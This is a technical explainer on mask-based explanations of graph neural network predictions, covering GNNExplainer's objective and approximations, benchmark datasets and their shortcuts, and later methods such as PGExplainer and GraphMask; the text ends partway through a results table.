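# Mask explanations of single graph neural network predictions and when they mislead

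## Graph neural networks and what a mask explanation shows

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, treating atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Other common inputs are social networks and collections of papers that cite one another. Like most neural networks, a GNN does not give reasons for its predictions. A mask explanation is an attempt to supply the reason for a single prediction. A procedure called an explainer gives a weight to each part of the input graph, and the user sees the parts with the highest weights, usually as a small highlighted piece of the graph. Many explainers are post-hoc, which means they work on a GNN that has already been trained and leave it unchanged. People want these explanations so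 that they can, for example, decide whether to trust a model or catch its systematic mistakes before using it. Both purposes require the highlighted piece to be what the prediction depended on, but a piece can look convincing and score well on the usual tests even when the prediction depended on something else.

### How a GNN computes a prediction

In the notation of *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024), a graph G consists of its nodes V, its edges E and a table X, which has one row of numbers for each node, called the node's features. An atom's features might record which element it is. In node classification, the GNN assigns a label to each node, such as the research field of a paper in a citation network. In graph classification, it assigns one label to the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations).

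The computation runs in rounds, one for each layer of the network. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) breaks a round into three steps. First, the GNN computes a message between each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current features. Each node then aggregates the messages that reach it, for instance by adding them up. Finally, a learned update function combines the result with the node's own features to produce the node's new features.

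Take four nodes in a row, A–B–C–D, with a single number each. Let the message be the sender's number, let aggregation be a sum, and let the update add that sum to the number the node already has. (A real GNN multiplies by trained weights and applies a non-linear function, but information travels along the same routes.)

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
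| After round 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| After round 3 | 9 | 20 | 28 | 21 |

In round 1, C receives 0 from B and 5 from D, so it moves from 0 to 5. That 5 reaches B in round 2 and A in round 3. If D starts at 0 instead of 5, A still has the value 2 after two rounds, but after three rounds it has 4 instead of 9. A two-layer GNN's prediction for A therefore cannot depend on D, whatever its weights are. In general, each round carries information one edge further, so with L layers the prediction for a node depends only on nodes within L steps of it. Ying and colleagues call this neighbourhood, with its edges and features, the node's computation graph, and their method relies on the fact that it fully determines the prediction.

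To classify a whole graph, a GNN also pools the final features of all the nodes into a single list of numbers by taking their mean, maximum or sum. An ordinary neural network then turns that list into a label. The computation graph is therefore the entire input graph, so no node or edge can be ruled out as too far away to affect the label.

### From weights to a highlighted subgraph

A computation graph is already a kind of explanation, since nothing outside it can have affected the prediction, but it is too big to be useful. In a dense network, three steps can take in thousands of nodes, and many of the messages make little difference to the result. A mask narrows the explanation by assigning a weight to each edge, node or feature and multiplying the corresponding part of the input by that weight. An edge mask scales each message by the weight on its edge. GNNExplainer, introduced by Ying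 and colleagues, learns one mask over edges and another over features. Longa and colleagues compared twelve explainers, six that weight edges and six that weight nodes. To make the two groups comparable, they converted edge weights to node weights by giving each node the average weight of its edges.

A mask is hard if every weight is 0 or 1, so that each part is either kept or removed, and soft if the weights can lie anywhere between. Soft masks are easier to learn, because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output and an optimiser can follow the slope. But the masked input then corresponds to no real graph. No molecule in a training set, for example, has a bond at 0.37 of its normal strength. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, describe this as the "introduced evidence" problem, because any fractional weight may add meaning or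 noise of its own. In the four-node example, a weight of 0.5 on the edge between C and D gives A a final value of 6.5, while the intact graph gives 9 and the graph without that edge gives 4.

The user seldom sees the weights. Consider a mutagenic molecule of about 30 atoms and 31 bonds, the average size in a collection that much of this literature uses. The explainer gives every bond a weight, then keeps either the bonds above a threshold or a fixed number of the highest-weighted ones. Ying and colleagues set a size limit of 10 for their real-world graphs. The bonds that are kept form the explanation subgraph, and the rest of the molecule is its complement. The user might see a ring of carbon atoms with a nitrogen and two oxygens attached, all in bold, and the rest of the molecule in grey. The user can't tell from this picture whether the eleventh bond scored nearly as high as the tenth.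 *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists this final presentation as one of three areas with common pitfalls, along with creating synthetic test data and choosing evaluation metrics.

### What the picture might mean

The nitrogen with two oxygens is a nitro group, NO2. A chemist who sees it in bold may conclude that the GNN relied on it, that it makes the molecule mutagenic, or that the molecule would lose its label without it. People easily confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false.

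High accuracy does not show what a GNN relied on in its computation. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN that was right 99.64% of the time on a synthetic task where graphs in one class contained a pattern called House-X. The GNN was also very likely to give that label to eight other patterns that shared a feature with House-X but belonged in a different class. It had learned a looser rule than the one that generated the labels. An explanation that highlighted House-X would have matched the labeling rule but misled anyone who assumed the GNN used that rule.

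The nitro group only partly explains what makes a molecule mutagenic. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) cites a list of 39 structural motifs linked to mutagenicity, along with "detoxifying" structures that can cancel their effects.

We can also ask what change to the graph would alter the prediction. Suppose a GNN assigns a class whenever it detects motif A or motif B, and a graph contains both. Removing either one alone doesn't change the prediction, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes in its discussion of work by Faber and colleagues, even though the computation responds to both. Changes that flip a prediction may also be impossible in practice. In *GNNX-BENCH* (2023), some methods for finding such changes proposed molecules that break the valency rules, which limit how many bonds an atom can form. The chemists its researchers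 consulted preferred a method that, in one example, removed the whole nitro group. Their preference is better evidence of which edit makes sense to a chemist than of how the GNN made its prediction.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately shows what the model's prediction depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect or have annotated. Plausibility is much easier to measure, since it only requires comparing the mask with an annotation. But a poor match can occur either because the explainer missed what the GNN used or because the GNN used something that people would not. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, concludes that the plausibility score cannot distinguish between these causes. A good match is ambiguous too, because an explainer can highlight the expected pattern when the GNN relied on something else.

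Researchers therefore also test masks on the GNN itself. An explanation subgraph is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph leaves the prediction the same. It is necessary if changing only the subgraph changes the prediction. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) makes these changes by deletion, and gives the example of a molecule whose mutagenic part is nitrobenzene, a benzene ring with a nitro group attached. A search for sufficiency alone finds the nitrobenzene plus stray edges from other carbon rings, because the test doesn't penalize extra edges, and even the whole molecule would pass. A search for necessity alone finds three edges. Deleting them breaks the nitrobenzene, but they are too few to identify it.

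The gap between sufficiency and necessity was also wide in their experiments. On a set of molecules, GNNExplainer's subgraphs were sufficient in 97% of cases and necessary in 72%. CF-GNNExplainer, a variant that looks for edges whose removal flips the prediction, found subgraphs that were sufficient in 7% of cases and necessary in 96%, though they were also about half the size. Fidelity scores measure these two properties by how the output responds to edited graphs, so they are evidence about faithfulness and can mislead when the edits are strange.

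### Test graphs with a supposed right answer

Real data rarely comes with a correct explanation to check a mask against, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) calls the deepest difficulty in the field. Researchers usually work around this by building synthetic graphs in which a small planted pattern, or motif, determines the label, and then treating the motif as the correct explanation.

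Ying and colleagues built several such datasets for node classification. Tree-Cycles starts from a balanced binary tree of eight levels and attaches 80 six-node rings at random places. The GNN has to predict whether a node belongs to the tree or to a ring. Tree-Grid is the same but with three-by-three grids instead of rings. All nodes have identical features, so the GNN can tell them apart only by the graph's structure. BA-2motifs is a graph classification dataset. Each graph is a random Barabási–Albert graph, in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges, plus either a five-node "house" or a five-node ring. The label indicates which was added.

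But the GNN may not have learned the rule behind the labels, and sometimes it cannot. Opposite corners of a three-by-three grid are four steps apart, so a three-layer GNN classifying a corner node has no access to the far corner, and the full grid cannot be a faithful explanation of that prediction. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe planted motifs as reasonable approximations of the truth. A GNN trained to distinguish motif A from motif B can also learn to predict A whenever it does not detect B. Motif A then plays no part in the prediction, and an explainer's failure to find it is not an error.

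BA-2motifs has a shortcut: the average number of edges per node reveals the label, because a house has six edges and a five-node ring has five. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found that this average was exactly 2 in every ring graph and 2.08 in every house graph. They trained GNNs of different designs, all of which reached perfect accuracy, and compared the resulting masks with two candidate answers, the planted motif and the set of well-connected nodes, defined as those with more than three edges. The score was the probability that a node in the candidate answer outranks a node outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the Integrated Gradients explainer, a Graph Isomorphism Network scored 1.0 against the motif and 0.41 against the well-connected nodes. A graph echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay at their initial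 random values, scored 0.78 against the motif and 1.0 against the well-connected nodes, so it had apparently used the shortcut. This inference depends on explainers, whose reliability is itself in doubt, but a second explainer also gave the echo state network a perfect score for the well-connected nodes.

The best-known real test data are molecules, but two different datasets are called MUTAG. The original, as *RelEx* (2020) describes it, has 188 compounds, all of them nitro compounds, so the presence of NO2 alone cannot separate its two classes. Ying and colleagues used the name for a different set of 4,337 molecules, which other papers call Mutagenicity, and many later papers followed them. They reported that GNNExplainer "correctly identifies" the carbon ring, NO2 and the amino group NH2 in an example from this larger set. Other researchers then treated NO2 and NH2 as the right answer.

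Tan and colleagues objected to NH2, partly because enzymes must activate the group and the original experiments left those enzymes out. That argument comes from the 1991 paper behind the 188 compounds, so it does not obviously apply to the larger set. They also cite a more relevant finding by Lin and colleagues, that NH2 correlates very little with the classification result.

Their counts for the larger set are also a problem for NO2. Only 448 of its 2,401 mutagens contain a benzene ring with a nitro group, and so do 83 of its 1,936 non-mutagens. The structure is good evidence of mutagenicity, since 84% of the molecules that contain it are mutagenic, but it works poorly as a complete rule. Calling a molecule mutagenic exactly when it has the structure is right 53% of the time, while calling every molecule mutagenic is right 55% of the time. Any GNN that does much better must be using something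 else for most of the mutagens. Tan and colleagues therefore kept only the 2,301 molecules that fit the rule, which makes nitrobenzene the right answer by construction, and their GNN reached 98% accuracy on those.

Newer benchmarks use more carefully chosen data. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) keeps BA-2motifs but, because of its known instabilities, adds tasks with chemical and visual rationales. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, assembled real molecules and tasks for which the reason behind each label is known. A GNN can still arrive at the label in another way, as the echo state network did with the houses and rings.

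## How GNNExplainer learns a mask for one prediction

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every prediction it explains. It uses gradient descent to find edge weights that make the GNN's predicted label as probable as possible on a small part of the computation graph. Ying and colleagues derived this procedure from a measure of information, but the derivation relies on approximations that affect what the final mask can show.

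As a toy example, suppose a GNN uses three edges to choose between two labels and gives the first label a score, or logit, of −1 + 3a₁ + 0.2a₂ − a₃. Each a is the weight of one edge, 1 if present and 0 if absent. Edge 1 is strong evidence for the label, edge 2 is weak evidence for it, and edge 3 is evidence against it. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a probability. The last column of the table is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which GNNExplainer minimises.

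| Edges kept | Logit | Probability of the first label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.8 | 0.14 | 1.95 |
| all | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

On the full graph the GNN gives the first label a probability of 0.77, so that is the prediction to explain.

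### From mutual information to a loss function

Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph G_S, with node features X_S, that has the highest mutual information with the label Y:

MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is zero when the GNN gives one label a probability of 1, and highest when all labels are equally likely. The first term is the same for every subgraph because the GNN does not change. Maximising the mutual information therefore means minimising the second term, the conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty that remains when the GNN is given only the subgraph.

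Low entropy means that the GNN is confident, but possibly in the wrong label. In the toy model, edge 1 alone gives the first label a probability of 0.88, and edge 3 alone gives the second label the same probability. The two subgraphs therefore have the same entropy, although one supports the prediction and the other contradicts it. The version of the objective that Ying and colleagues actually optimise avoids this problem, as shown below.

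Checking every subgraph is not feasible. A molecule with 31 bonds has more than two billion sets of bonds to consider. Ying and colleagues therefore let the subgraph be random, with each edge present or absent independently of the others, and look for the best probabilities. (Treating the edges as independent is called a mean-field approximation.) The goal is now to minimise the average entropy over random subgraphs:

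min E[H(Y | G = G_S)]

Estimating this average would take many runs of the GNN on sampled subgraphs. They replace it with a single run on the average graph, in which each edge has a fractional weight equal to its probability:

min H(Y | G = E[G_S])

Ying and colleagues justify the swap with Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function's values with its value at the average input. The inequality requires a convex function, one that curves upwards like a bowl. They say that neural networks do not satisfy this assumption, but that in their experiments, minimisation with suitable penalties often led to good explanations.

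The derivation would have a gap even if the assumption held. The paper calls the second expression an upper bound on the first, but for a convex function Jensen's inequality makes it a lower bound, so minimising it doesn't limit how large the first can be. The toy model, whose loss is convex, gives an example. Suppose edges 2 and 3 are dropped and edge 1 is kept half the time. The loss is 0.13 with edge 1 and 1.31 without it, for an average of 0.72. Giving edge 1 a weight of 0.5 instead produces a loss of only 0.47. A fractional mask can therefore have a lower loss than the average over the real subgraphs it stands for.

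The fractional weights come from a table M of unrestricted numbers, one for each pair of nodes. The sigmoid function σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The GNN then runs on A_c ⊙ σ(M), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry and A_c is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each edge in the computation graph and a 0 elsewhere. Since a missing edge has a 0 in A_c, the mask can weaken edges but never add them.

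For users who want to know why the model predicted a particular label, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy for that label, ŷ:

min over M of −log P(Y = ŷ | G = A_c ⊙ σ(M), X = X_c)

This loss, shown in the table, separates edge 1 (0.13) from edge 3 (2.13), which the entropy could not do. Replacing ŷ with another label would show which edges would push the GNN towards that label. At each step, GNNExplainer runs the GNN on the masked graph, calculates how a small change in each entry of M would affect the loss, and adjusts the entries to reduce the loss. Ying and colleagues repeat this for 100 to 300 steps.

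### Penalties and the final cut

The loss gives no reason to drop an edge that does no harm, so Ying and colleagues add penalties. A size penalty adds up the mask's weights. An entropy penalty is highest for a weight of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, which pushes the mask towards a clear choice. DGL's *HeteroGNNExplainer*, a documentation page for the software package Deep Graph Library, writes the full objective as

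l(y, ŷ) + α₁‖M‖₁ + α₂H(M) + β₁‖F‖₁ + β₂H(F)

Here l is the prediction loss, M is the edge mask and F is a similar mask over node features. The α and β values set the strength of each penalty and default to 0.005, 1, 1 and 0.1, in the order shown. Ying and colleagues also use 0.005 for subgraph size, but they use 0.1 for feature size. They add another penalty, weighted 0.5, based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how the nodes are connected.

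These settings can change which edges the explanation includes, even when the GNN stays the same. In the toy model, adding edge 2 to edge 1 lowers the loss by about 0.022, so the best explanation includes edge 2 when the penalty is 0.005 per edge but not when it is 0.03.

After training, a threshold removes the low-weight edges. Ying and colleagues look for the highest threshold that leaves a connected piece of at least K_M, a size they choose in advance. (Their formal problem statement makes K_M a maximum instead.) For node classification, they keep the piece that contains the node being explained. For graph classification, they keep the largest piece, although they point out that a faithful explanation need not be connected there, because the GNN pools information from all the nodes. If a GNN relied on two nitro groups at opposite ends of a molecule, keeping only the largest piece could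 remove one of them from the explanation.

### Why the mask leaves out evidence against the prediction

Keeping edges 1 and 2 gives the lowest loss in the table, with a probability of 0.90. Edge 1 alone gives 0.88, which is also well above the 0.77 that the GNN assigned to the full graph. A mask can lower the loss by dropping evidence against the prediction, and the objective doesn't compare the resulting probability with the original 0.77.

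If the subgraph has room for two edges, GNNExplainer's loss therefore favours edges 1 and 2. Edges 1 and 3 would better reproduce the original output, giving 0.73. Edge 3 is the reason the GNN was not more confident, so it matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the prediction. But GNNExplainer pushes edge 3's mask weight towards zero, and the size penalty does the same to an edge with no effect, so the user cannot tell from a low weight whether the GNN ignored an edge or counted it against the label.

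*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) tested how much GNNExplainer's optimisation adds beyond a simple rule called Positive Gradients. The rule gives an edge a score of 1 if slightly increasing its weight would raise the output, and 0 otherwise. On simple models, GNNExplainer's masks were close to these scores. In the toy model, the rule would give edges 1 and 2 the same score, even though edge 1 adds fifteen times as much to the logit.

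### Masking node features

The feature mask F has one entry for each feature, which applies to every node in the explanation. Multiplying each feature by its entry would set unneeded features to zero, but it could miss features whose value of zero is informative. Suppose the nodes are borrowers, one feature counts missed payments, and the GNN approves a loan because the count is 0. Multiplying 0 by any entry leaves it at 0, so changing this feature's entry can't affect the prediction. The size penalty would then drive the entry down, and the explanation would omit the feature that decided the case.

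Ying and colleagues avoid this by replacing an unneeded feature with a value drawn from the data:

X = Z + (X_S − Z) ⊙ F

X_S holds the original features and Z holds the sampled ones. The GNN receives the original value where F is 1, because the two Z terms cancel, and the sampled value where F is 0. If Z gives the borrower 4 missed payments, the GNN receives a count of 4 when F = 0 and a count of 2 when F = 0.5. Hiding the true count of 0 now makes the prediction worse, so training raises the weight on that feature. Sampling Z repeatedly during training averages over many possible replacements. The formula also keeps the randomness in Z separate from F, so gradient descent can still adjust F.

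The edge mask has no equivalent of Z. When it removes an edge, nothing replaces that edge, and the GNN makes its prediction from the graph without it.

### The original experiments

Ying and colleagues tested the method on four synthetic node-classification datasets. Tree-Cycles and Tree-Grid attach rings and grids, respectively, to a tree. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node houses to a 300-node Barabási–Albert graph and adds some random edges. The GNN classifies each node as being at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. BA-Community joins two such graphs and gives the nodes random features drawn from normal distributions. Its eight classes depend on a node's role and which of the two graphs it belongs to. The GNNs reached at least 95% accuracy on these tasks.

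Ying and colleagues tested whether an explanation's edge weights separated the edges of the planted motif from the others. They compared GNNExplainer with the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to each edge, and with the attention weights of a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average, and its largest advantage was 43.0%, on Tree-Grid. They set K_M to the true size of each motif, which a user explaining a real prediction would not know.

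Ying and colleagues' evidence from real data was a set of example pictures. For the 4,337 molecules they called MUTAG, the pictures included the carbon ring and the NO2 and NH2 groups discussed above. A feature mask for one molecule highlighted carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen, while the gradient method also gave high scores to irrelevant features. The other dataset had 2,000 Reddit threads, with users as nodes and replies as edges, and the GNN classified each thread as question-and-answer or general discussion. In the question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three users connected to many others, whom Ying and colleagues interpreted as experts answering questions. In the discussions, it highlighted branching, tree-like patterns. Both patterns are plausible, but Ying and colleagues did not check in this experiment whether the GNN depended on them.

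### How the PyTorch Geometric version differs

PyTorch Geometric, a popular software library for GNNs, includes its own GNNExplainer, which differs from the paper in some ways that affect the results. The most important difference is that the version 2.5.0 code, *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, multiplies each feature by its mask weight and does not use Z. The feature mask therefore cannot show when a zero is informative, which is the problem Ying and colleagues introduced Z to solve.

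The code also leaves out the Laplacian penalty and the search for a connected piece. It returns soft weights, so the user has to choose a cutoff. It gives a final score of zero to any edge whose gradient was exactly zero at the first step. This removes edges outside the computation graph, but it can also remove an edge whose signal happened to be blocked at the random starting weights. All explainers in a session share one set of penalty settings, so changing a penalty for one explainer also changes it for the ones created later.

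The PyTorch Geometric 2.7.0 documentation page *torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GNNExplainer* lists the same default training schedule of 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. This implementation also adds support for graphs with several types of nodes and edges, and the documentation suggests adjusting the size penalty when nodes have more neighbours than in the original datasets.

The short training schedule limits how far the mask can move. The optimiser, Adam, scales each step by the recent size of that entry's own gradients, so an entry of M usually moves by about the learning rate or less per step, whatever the gradient's size. In 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it can move by about 1 in total, so an edge that starts at a weight of 0.5 ends between about 0.27 and 0.73. At the paper's stated learning rate of 0.001, the weight can rise only to about 0.57 after 300 steps. The entropy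 penalty can therefore do little to push weights close to 0 or 1, and the threshold mostly determines which edges are kept.

Adam's scaling also helps explain why a strong edge and a weak one can get similar weights. In the toy model, the weights of edges 1 and 2 would rise at similar speeds, and their random starting values could determine which ended up higher. For a molecule of 30 atoms, the starting entries of M have a standard deviation of about 0.26, a sizeable fraction of the amount they can change.

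### Accuracy in later tests

*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* repeated the planted-motif test and found that the results depended heavily on the score used. For nodes at the top of a house in BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer scored 0.98 on the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a motif edge outranks an edge outside the motif. Most edges outside the motif are easy to rank low, so this score can be high even when several wrong edges appear near the top. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the highest-ranked edges, was 0.69. For the middle nodes, the two scores were 0.98 and 0.51.

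When the same study thresholded the masks to six edges, 66% of the subgraphs for top nodes led the GNN to a different label from the one being explained, compared with 19% for BA-Shapes as a whole. The study also measured the entropy to be minimised in the original derivation. For the middle nodes, the average entropy was 0.96 when the GNN saw only the house and 0.93 when it saw the whole computation graph. In such a case, even perfect optimisation would give no reason to choose the house, except that it is smaller.

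Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021) got much lower scores on the same datasets in *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, where they ran GNNExplainer with ten random seeds as a baseline for their own method. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.763 on BA-Shapes, 0.668 on Tree-Grid and 0.637 on MUTAG. On Tree-Cycles it was 0.479, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random scores, whereas *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* had reported 0.71 for the ring nodes. The GNNs and explainer settings differed, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how GNNExplainer will perform on another model.

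A low score against a motif could still mean that the GNN used something else. In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by testing explanations only against the model's behaviour. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations. To measure what they call pertinence, they deleted edges one at a time in the explainer's order and again in random orders. The score is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than random deletion has, so random rankings should score about 0.5.

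GNNExplainer's edge rankings had a pertinence score of 0.54 for both node and edge classification. On tasks where the GNN predicts a number instead of a label, they scored 0.48 for nodes and 0.60 for edges. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on the same four groups of tasks. It took at most 0.03 seconds per explanation, while GNNExplainer took about 1 to 3 seconds. Pertinence is somewhat harsh because it counts ties as failures, but that applies to every method. GNNExplainer did better on features than on edges, scoring 0.90 for node classification against 0.94 for Input×Gradient.

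These results weaken the original argument for learning a mask. Ying and colleagues had called gradient methods unsuitable for graphs because the gradient for an edge that is either present or absent may be large over only a tiny range of weights. GNNExplainer may do worse because its masks barely separate strong supporting edges from weak ones, and pertinence depends on deleting the strong ones first. Nerini and colleagues suggest instead that it has no access to the model's internals and relies on random perturbations, but that doesn't fit the method, which follows gradients through the GNN at every step.

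GNNExplainer does better against some other explainers. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compared the PyTorch Geometric version with SubgraphX, which searches through subgraphs directly. The comparison deleted the same number of edges for each method and counted how often the prediction flipped. The results favoured GNNExplainer in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and GNN and were inconclusive in the other two.

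### Different masks from different starts

In the experiments by Spinelli and colleagues, GNNExplainer's average accuracy hardly changed between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 or less on every dataset. It could still have highlighted different edges each time. *GNNX-BENCH* ran GNNExplainer three times on the same GNN and compared the ten highest-scoring edges using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. The benchmark also compared masks for GNNs of different designs.

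| Dataset | Average edges per graph | Same GNN, different starts | Different GNN designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 97 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 32 | 0.44 | 0.37–0.39 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.42–0.43 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 20 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.55–0.57 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A similarity of 0.46 means that two runs on a typical mutagenicity molecule agree on about six of the ten edges. On IMDB-B they agree on about three. The high figure for AIDS is weaker evidence of stability, because ten edges are most of a typical graph in that dataset. Overall, GNNExplainer was the least stable of the five methods tested. RCExplainer, which selects edges that stay important when the graph changes slightly, scored at least 0.70 on every dataset.

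The last two columns are nearly the same, so the random start seems to account for most of the disagreement in both. If the masks mainly reflected what each GNN depends on, two masks for one GNN would agree much more than masks for two different GNNs. *GNNX-BENCH* also found that the quality of the explanations stayed stable while their edges changed, and concluded that many predictions have several explanations of similar quality. A single run of GNNExplainer shows the user only one of them.

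Nerini and colleagues measured a stability of at least 0.96 for GNNExplainer's edge masks, where 1 means identical, but they compared the masks' weights rather than their top ten edges. Masks whose weights are all close together score high even if their rankings disagree. For example, a mask with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 on two edges has a stability of 0.90 against a mask with those weights reversed, yet a user who sees only the top-ranked edge would get opposite explanations. Nerini and colleagues still recommend running GNNExplainer several times before relying on its scores. Averaging the runs reduces the influence of any one starting point, but if the runs found different subgraphs that each support the prediction, the highest-scoring edges in the average may not form any of those subgraphs.

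## Other ways of learning masks

GNNExplainer fits a separate mask to each prediction. It trains that mask on graphs with fractional edges and does not replace the edges it removes. Later methods change one or more of these choices, which affects what a user can learn about the GNN from a highlighted subgraph.

### One network for many predictions

In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), Luo, Cheng and colleagues introduced PGExplainer, which trains one small neural network to predict edge weights for a whole set of graphs or nodes. For an edge between nodes i and j, this network takes the final representations that the GNN computed for the two nodes, z_i and z_j, and outputs a single number:

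ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j])

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an ordinary neural network. The square brackets join the two lists end to end. For node classification, the input also includes the representation of the node being explained, because an edge can matter for one node's label but not for another's.

During training, PGExplainer turns ω into a random edge weight e. It draws a number ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

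e_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ)

The weights follow a binary concrete distribution, which is a smooth substitute for tossing a biased coin. All the randomness is in ε, so gradient descent can still adjust ω. The temperature τ sets how coin-like the result is. Near zero, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is σ(ω). For an edge with ω = 2, that chance is 0.88, and three draws of ε give these weights:

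| ε | τ = 0.1 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures worked well for PGExplainer, and lowered τ only from 5 to 2 during training, so the GNN mostly received fractional edge weights. These settings don't support Tan and colleagues' claim that PGExplainer solves the "introduced evidence" problem because its masks are approximately discrete.

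The loss is also different. PGExplainer compares the GNN's output on the masked graph with its full original output, including the probabilities of the labels it did not predict:

−Σ_c P(Y = c | G) log P(Y = c | masked G)

Training sums this loss over several random masks for each instance and over all instances. In the toy model from the previous section, the loss is 0.54 for edges 1 and 3 and 0.61 for edges 1 and 2. Training therefore favours the first pair, which includes the evidence against the prediction. GNNExplainer would drop that evidence.

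The shared network also gives the same ω to any two edges whose end nodes have the same representations, so the explainer can't keep one and drop the other. In an example molecule from Luo and colleagues, PGExplainer marked both nitro groups, while GNNExplainer marked part of one and some carbon rings. When Luo and colleagues increased the number of training instances from 1 to 30, accuracy against the planted motifs rose and varied less between runs. Trained on a single instance, PGExplainer becomes a per-instance method like GNNExplainer.

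A trained PGExplainer can explain a new graph without further optimisation. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that PGExplainer took 0.02 seconds per molecule after 362 seconds of training, while GNNExplainer took 16.2 seconds per molecule. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less time overall, including training, if there are at least 23 molecules to explain.

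PGExplainer has no feature mask, and it has not been accurate in every later test. Luo and colleagues reported gains of up to 24.7% over the best earlier method on graph classification. But Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) found in *Zorro* that only 19% of the nodes PGExplainer selected on BA-Community belonged to the planted house, compared with 40% for GNNExplainer.

### Replacing messages instead of deleting them

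Deleting an edge removes its message, but it also changes how many messages a node receives. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, point out that a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when some nodes have few. An edge might then seem important only because the GNN needs something to arrive along it. Their method, GraphMask, replaces the message with a learned baseline:

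m̃ = z·m + (1 − z)·b

Here m is the original message, z is a gate that is 1 to keep the message and 0 to mask it, and b is a list of numbers that GraphMask learns once for each layer. Each edge has a separate gate in every layer, so the explanation also shows in which layers the GNN used the edge.

GraphMask stretches the binary concrete distribution slightly beyond 0 and 1 and then clips it back to that range, so a gate can be exactly 0 or 1. An exact zero matters because even a small positive weight can let information through. Training minimizes the number of open gates while keeping the masked output within a set tolerance of the original.

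GraphMask's baseline can hide a prediction's dependence on the number of edges. In a GNN that adds up its messages, every masked edge still contributes b, so the sum still depends on the number of edges after GraphMask has masked them all. A GNN that classified the BA-2motifs graphs by their average number of edges per node might therefore make the same predictions with every message masked, and GraphMask would then find no important edges. The baseline also may not resemble any message the GNN received in training.

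### How a mask overfits a single example

GraphMask also predicts its gates with a small network shared across the dataset. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this design because fitting a mask to one example can cause what they call hindsight bias. A search that is given the GNN's prediction can find a small set of edges that reproduces it, whether or not the GNN relied on those edges.

They demonstrated this with a counting task. Each graph is a star with 6 to 12 outer nodes, each joined to a central node by a coloured edge. The GNN is given two colours and must decide whether the first has more edges than the second. A one-layer GNN got every example right. Since it had to count both colours to do so, the correct explanation is every edge of either colour and no others.

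Suppose a GNN predicts whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones, and the graph has four black, two blue and three grey edges. A mask that keeps a single black edge still gives the right answer, because one is more than zero. If a graph has at least as many blue edges as black ones, the mask can drop every edge, because zero is not more than zero. Both masks preserve the prediction with as few edges as possible, but neither shows that the GNN counted the edges of both colours.

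Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the masks with the correct explanation. Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, recall is the share of correct edges that the method selected, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
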